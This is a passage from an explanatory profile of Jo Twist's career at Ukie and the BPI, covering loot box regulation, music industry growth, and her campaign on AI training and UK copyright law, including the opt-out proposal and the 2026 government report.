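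Wilson, who sat beside her, was more conciliatory. He called the World Health Organization's definition reasonable and said companies should share anonymised data. This was easier for him because TIGA had looked at 150 games released by British-owned developers in 2018 and found no loot boxes in any of them, whereas Ukie also represented the big publishers.

Afterwards Collins accused the industry of "waiting to be told what to do by others", according to GamesIndustry.biz's *British technology inquiry chair says industry is only "paying lip service"*. In September 2019 his committee called on the government to regulate loot boxes under gambling law and ban their sale to children. It also complained of a "lack of honesty and transparency" among some games and social media companies, according to Wired-Gov's *Immersive and addictive technologies report published*.

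Ministers had been closer to Ukie's position from the start. About a week after Twist's hearing, the digital minister, Margot James, disputed that loot boxes were gambling but wanted more research, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Digital Minister Margot James defends loot boxes*. When the government replied to the committee, Twist said she was "pleased" that it had recognised the industry's efforts, including a Ukie campaign to get more parents to use spending and time controls.

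In July 2022 the government decided not to extend gambling law to loot boxes. It told companies to stop children buying them without a parent's consent, and said it might still legislate if they failed. In July 2023, as Twist was starting at the BPI, Ukie published 11 voluntary principles for the industry, which covered parental consent and telling players the odds. Publishers had avoided the law that MPs wanted, but they had to accept that loot boxes needed special rules, something Twist had been reluctant to say in 2019.

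### Leaving Ukie

When Ukie announced Twist's departure in February 2023, PocketGamer.biz credited her with helping to bring in the tax relief and the PEGI age ratings for games. The credit for the ratings is generous, because Parliament passed the law behind them in 2010, before she took the job, though it did not take effect until her first summer there.

Sam Collins and Dan Wood, two of Twist's senior managers, ran Ukie together until Poole took over. Collins became chief commercial officer and Wood continued as strategic project lead, according to Kerr's *Jo Twist stepping down as CEO of UK video game trade body* (2023).

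## What has she done and argued at the BPI, and where does she stand on AI?

Geoff Taylor left as the BPI's chief executive in December 2022, and Sophie Jones, the chief strategy officer, ran the organisation in the interim until Twist started in July 2023. When the BPI announced Twist's appointment in February 2023, her own statement was about growing the market and boosting exports, while Jones mentioned AI as one of "the new disruptions on the horizon".

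BPI members account for 85% of the music sold in the UK, according to Leaders in Sport's *Leading the UK music industry through a period of transformational change*. The BPI lobbies for them and runs events such as the BRIT Awards.

### What has changed at the BPI?

The most visible change under Twist has been the BRITs' first move out of London. The February 2026 ceremony took place at Manchester's Co-op Live arena, and the BPI told Parliament that the 2027 awards would also be in Manchester. Twist has said Andy Burnham played "a key role" in supporting the move. Burnham has since become Prime Minister, which probably helps the BPI get a hearing, but his support for the move does not commit him to the BPI's view of copyright.

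The BPI and the Association of Independent Music, which represents independent labels, also worked on principles for paying musicians. MPs had complained in 2021, before Twist arrived, about how little many musicians earned from streaming. When the government announced the principles in 2025, it estimated that commitments from the UK arms of the three major labels would bring creators "tens of millions of pounds" by 2030, according to UK Parliament. That is small compared with the well over £2 billion that Twist says UK labels spent between 2020 and 2024 on marketing and on finding and developing artists.

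In an early interview, Music Week's *Game On*, she said music companies could learn from how games build communities of players, and pointed to artists' performances in Fortnite. She also admitted that at Ukie she had been "jealous" of the Music Export Growth Scheme, which the BPI manages and the government backs.

### Her 2026 plan for growth

Twist gave her speech "British Music: Going for Growth" in Manchester on 8 October 2026, and the BPI published it as *Dr Jo Twist OBE gives speech at Beyond The Music 2026*. She described five "levers" for growth, starting with sustained investment by the industry. She argued that talented artists also need labels, managers, publishers and venues willing to spend money for years before seeing a return.

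Her second focus was exports, which earned British recorded music a record £800.3 million in 2025, up by more than 50% in five years. Twist also warned that the UK's share of the global market had been steadily declining, which can happen even as exports rise if the rest of the market is growing faster. She said small labels found it especially hard to compete now that listeners can play music from any country, and she wanted to keep working with the government on trade.

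She also said music contributed £8 billion to the economy in 2024 and earned £4.8 billion from exports. Those figures cover the whole music industry, including concerts and publishing, so they are much larger than the labels' own. The journalist Rhian Jones (2026) reported in *Trade Craft* that UK Music, the industry's umbrella body, has since put the 2025 totals at £8.4 billion and £5 billion. In July 2026 the government promised £45 million over three years for music projects, after UK Music and its partners asked for more support.

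As at Ukie, Twist mixed statistics with stories a minister might remember. She borrowed Burnham's promise of growth "in every postcode" and mentioned The Smiths gold disc in his office. The figures are good evidence that music matters to the economy, but they do not show how much of the growth came from government help.

### What has she said about AI?

Twist first argued publicly about AI and copyright in August 2023, six weeks into the job. A committee of MPs had published a report telling the government at the time to abandon its plan to let AI developers mine copyright works without permission. Twist welcomed the report and said policy must not give AI "a free ride", according to Music Week's *'AI cannot get a free ride'*.

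Twist made a fuller case that autumn in The House, a magazine about Parliament. She wanted developers and policymakers to accept that training AI on music requires permission and payment. She said nobody should take an artist's voice or image without consent, and she asked for "robust record-keeping" of the music that AI systems use and generate. She also wrote that the right policy could lead to "a new golden age of music" that would benefit technology companies too.

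Twist's demands have changed little since then. In her April 2024 speech, *Opening speech from BPI CEO Dr Jo Twist OBE*, she asked all political parties to put human creativity "front and centre" in policymaking. That December the new Labour government proposed its own exception for AI, and her language became harsher. When ministers published a plan for AI in January 2025, she welcomed its aims for public services but asked why AI firms should be allowed to "plunder the creative industries", according to Record of the Day's *BPI CEO Dr Jo Twist OBE responds to the AI Opportunities Action*.

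At the SXSW London festival in June 2025, Twist showed a slide that said "don't let AI steal our music", one of her five requests. Another was to build music and technology "in tandem". In the speech, *SXSW London keynote*, she called music "one of the purest expressions of our humanity" and cited new research with 500 people aged 18 to 25, for whom it was a way to make friends and express themselves.

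By October 2025 she was stressing the companies behind the artists. Music Week's *BPI leaders at Labour conference call on government to protect IP* reported that she said at the Labour Party conference that the government must support "the businesses and industry investment" as well as creators. City AM's *Dua Lipa and Olivia Dean drive UK music boom despite fragile backdrop* reported that when the BPI released its 2025 sales figures, she again said continued success depended on policy support and copyright.

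"Steal" and "plunder" are campaigners' words. A label still has its recording after a developer copies it, but it loses control, a possible fee and perhaps some sales to AI-generated music. Those losses could be serious, but whether the copying was illegal depends on where it happened.

### How would an opt-out work?

Anyone who copies a recording in the UK already needs permission unless an exception applies. The exceptions are narrow. One allows data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material to find patterns, but only for non-commercial research.

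In December 2024 the government proposed a much broader exception, which would have let developers copy works to train commercial AI unless the owner had opted out. Developers would have needed lawful access to a work, for example because it was free to view online, but would not have had to ask or pay the owner. The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the proposal in detail.

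Suppose a small label owns 500 recordings and wants to keep them out of AI training. Under the opt-out proposal, it would have had to:

1. **Check its rights.** The label may own the recordings while songwriters or publishers own the music and lyrics. It was unclear what would happen if only one of them opted out.
2. **Reserve those rights in a form that software can read.** On its own website, the label could use robots.txt, a file that tells web crawlers which pages to avoid.
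3. **Deal with copies elsewhere.** If each recording appeared on ten websites, there would be 5,000 copies, many of them on sites the label did not control. A central register could help, but the government had not settled whether an entry there would count.
4. **Find out whether developers had complied.** Some might have copied the recordings before the label opted out.

If the law requires permission first, most of this work falls to the developer. It must find out who owns the 500 recordings and the songs on them, agree terms with each owner and leave out whatever it cannot license. The label can wait for an offer, because the developer cannot treat silence as consent.

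This is manageable for one label, but a developer that wants millions of tracks may have to negotiate with thousands of owners, which a start-up would struggle to afford. Collective licensing, in which one organisation sells permission on behalf of many owners, could reduce the cost.

### How good are her arguments?

Developers' best argument against needing consent is that AI training takes only what copyright has never protected. Copyright covers how an author expresses an idea, but anyone can use the idea itself. Google told the government that its models are "not databases" and store "learned relationships". On this view, a model trained on thousands of songs has learned how choruses usually work, much as a young songwriter does.

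But a developer has to copy the songs before a model can learn from them, and that copying needs permission. Models can also memorise what they are trained on. A Munich court held that song lyrics produced by an OpenAI model were evidence that it had memorised them. Twist's view of current British law is therefore well founded. It is less clear that the law should stay that way, since Parliament already allows some copying without consent, for purposes such as quotation and news reporting, where it thinks the public benefits enough.

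On payment, she argues that labels need income from recordings to invest in new artists. Other rights holders told the government that licensed music would be "competing with free" if developers could use most works for nothing. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, replied that developers will train AI models on British works anyway. If they do so abroad, Britain loses the jobs and investment, and British labels may still not get paid.

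This is a serious objection, because the largest developers told the UK Government that they train their main models outside the UK, usually in the United States. But the case for changing British law is also weaker because developers choose a country partly for its energy prices and computing facilities. The government concluded that an opt-out exception might not persuade many of them to move their training to the UK.

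American law may also protect developers less than they hoped. They rely on "fair use", which allows some copying without permission if a court considers it fair. Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects 'fair use' defense over AI training* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a US appeals court rejected this defence from an AI company that had copied material belonging to Thomson Reuters. The company had built a legal research tool, so the courts may still treat a music generator differently.

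Scientists and small companies have a better claim to an exception. The BioIndustry Association, which represents life-science companies, told the government that its members had trouble getting data and understanding what they were allowed to do with it. Responding to the 2025 AI plan, Twist said ministers had not explained why better public services required "upending" copyright. She has a point, since software that screens for breast cancer can be built without pop songs. Her objection supports keeping music out of an exception, but it doesn't count against a narrower one for medical research.

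Twist's request for records is probably her strongest. Technology companies said they supported transparency but wanted general, industry-led commitments, to keep the rules from becoming too burdensome. Rights holders need more than that to prove a case. When the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over an image generator trained abroad, the court accepted that a model could in principle be an illegal copy. Getty lost on that point because there was no evidence that this model contained its pictures, and the ruling was under appeal when the government reported in March 2026.

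Better records would help under either system, because a label needs to know what a developer copied to check that an opt-out was respected or to ask for a fee. But better records would not make training illegal in a country that allows it.

Google thought existing tools for opting out, such as robots.txt, could give owners "choice and control". The Creators' Rights Alliance, which represents writers, musicians and other creators, called opting out "impossible" for large volumes of work. Several developers thought opting out could be made easy, but worried that so many owners would then do it that the exception would be of little use. OpenAI also feared having to repeatedly check for new opt-outs, remove works and retrain its models.

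The government could not predict how many works would remain available. This is a basic problem with the proposal as a compromise, because developers would have gained most if owners had found it too hard to opt out.

### What has the government decided?

The consultation ran from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025 and drew 11,520 responses. Only 3% supported the government's opt-out proposal, while 81% wanted developers to need a licence in all cases. This showed ministers how much opposition they would face, though most responses reflected the views of rights holders and the creative industries rather than the general public, and many people used template letters.

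Parliament was debating a data bill at the same time, and copyright became one of the main points of dispute. The resulting Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required the government to publish a report on copyright and AI and an assessment of the economic effects. The Act did not settle whether developers could train on copyright works without permission. Liz Kendall, then Technology Secretary, later told a parliamentary committee that the government was having "a genuine reset moment", according to UK Parliament.

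In March 2026 a House of Lords committee recommended that the government put licensing first, reject an exception for commercial data mining and make developers disclose what they train on, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*. The government published its own report about a week later, on 18 March, dropping the opt-out as its preferred policy without choosing another. Ministers said they would not change copyright law until they were confident that reform would help both the creative industries and AI.

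The UK government was not fully persuaded by the labels' case either. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* called the economic effect of the current data mining rules uncertain and said the rules were "potentially limiting growth". The government also decided, for now, not to extend UK copyright law to models trained abroad, partly because developers might withdraw their products from Britain.

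Instead, ministers promised four pieces of work, which they listed in UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026):

- A consultation in summer 2026 on digital replicas, which are AI imitations of a person's voice or appearance.
- A taskforce on labelling AI-generated content, with an interim report in the autumn.
- A review of how creators can control their work online, including what developers should disclose.
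- A working group on helping independent creators and small organisations to license their work.

The first and third cover much of what Twist asked for in 2023, but progress has been slow. In August 2026 the government answered Phelan's petition for compulsory disclosure, *Protect creators' rights*, by pointing to the review it had announced in March. World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK's first Cabinet-level AI Minister* reports that Kanishka Narayan had become the first AI minister in the Cabinet a month earlier, with no mention of intellectual property.

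On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, chair of the Commons culture committee, wrote to ask which minister was now responsible for AI and copyright. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), she also asked when the consultation on digital replicas would start, since summer had passed without it.

Twist and the many others who opposed the opt-out have stopped it for now, but they have not won new rules on disclosure. Developers still generally need permission to copy recordings in the UK for commercial training, though those that train their models in the United States have to follow American law instead.

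### Which AI does the BPI support?

Twist does not object to AI in music as such. In her 2023 article she wrote of its "tremendous opportunities" to support human artists, and her biographies list her as a member of a UKRI advisory team on AI. The BPI published a report with the consultancy WPI Economics on licensing music for AI. The former culture minister Vaizey writes in *Copyright isn't dead in the age of AI* that the report profiled services such as Klay Vision and Voice Swap, which have licences from some of the world's largest music rights holders.

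*Sound check the future of music*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, reported that Universal has also licensed recordings and songs to Spotify for a tool that lets fans make covers and remixes. The music industry has settled some of its lawsuits against AI developers, while others continue. These deals support Twist's claim that AI companies can get permission and still make products, but they do not show that a company could license everything it needs for a large general-purpose model.

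Small labels have had much less of this business. Nearly 80% of the independent record companies surveyed for the BPI's report thought licensing music for AI was key to future growth, but fewer than 20% were doing it. Vaizey saw "enormous growth potential" in the gap. It may also mean that AI companies prefer to deal with a few large labels. The Association of Independent Music told the government that "very few smaller AI developers" had approached the independent sector.

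Musicians cannot be sure of a share either. The Creators' Rights Alliance said few AI deals had benefited individual creators, and expected any payments to be very small. Twist often speaks of artists and labels together, but a licence fee goes first to whoever owns the rights, and how much an artist receives depends on the contract.
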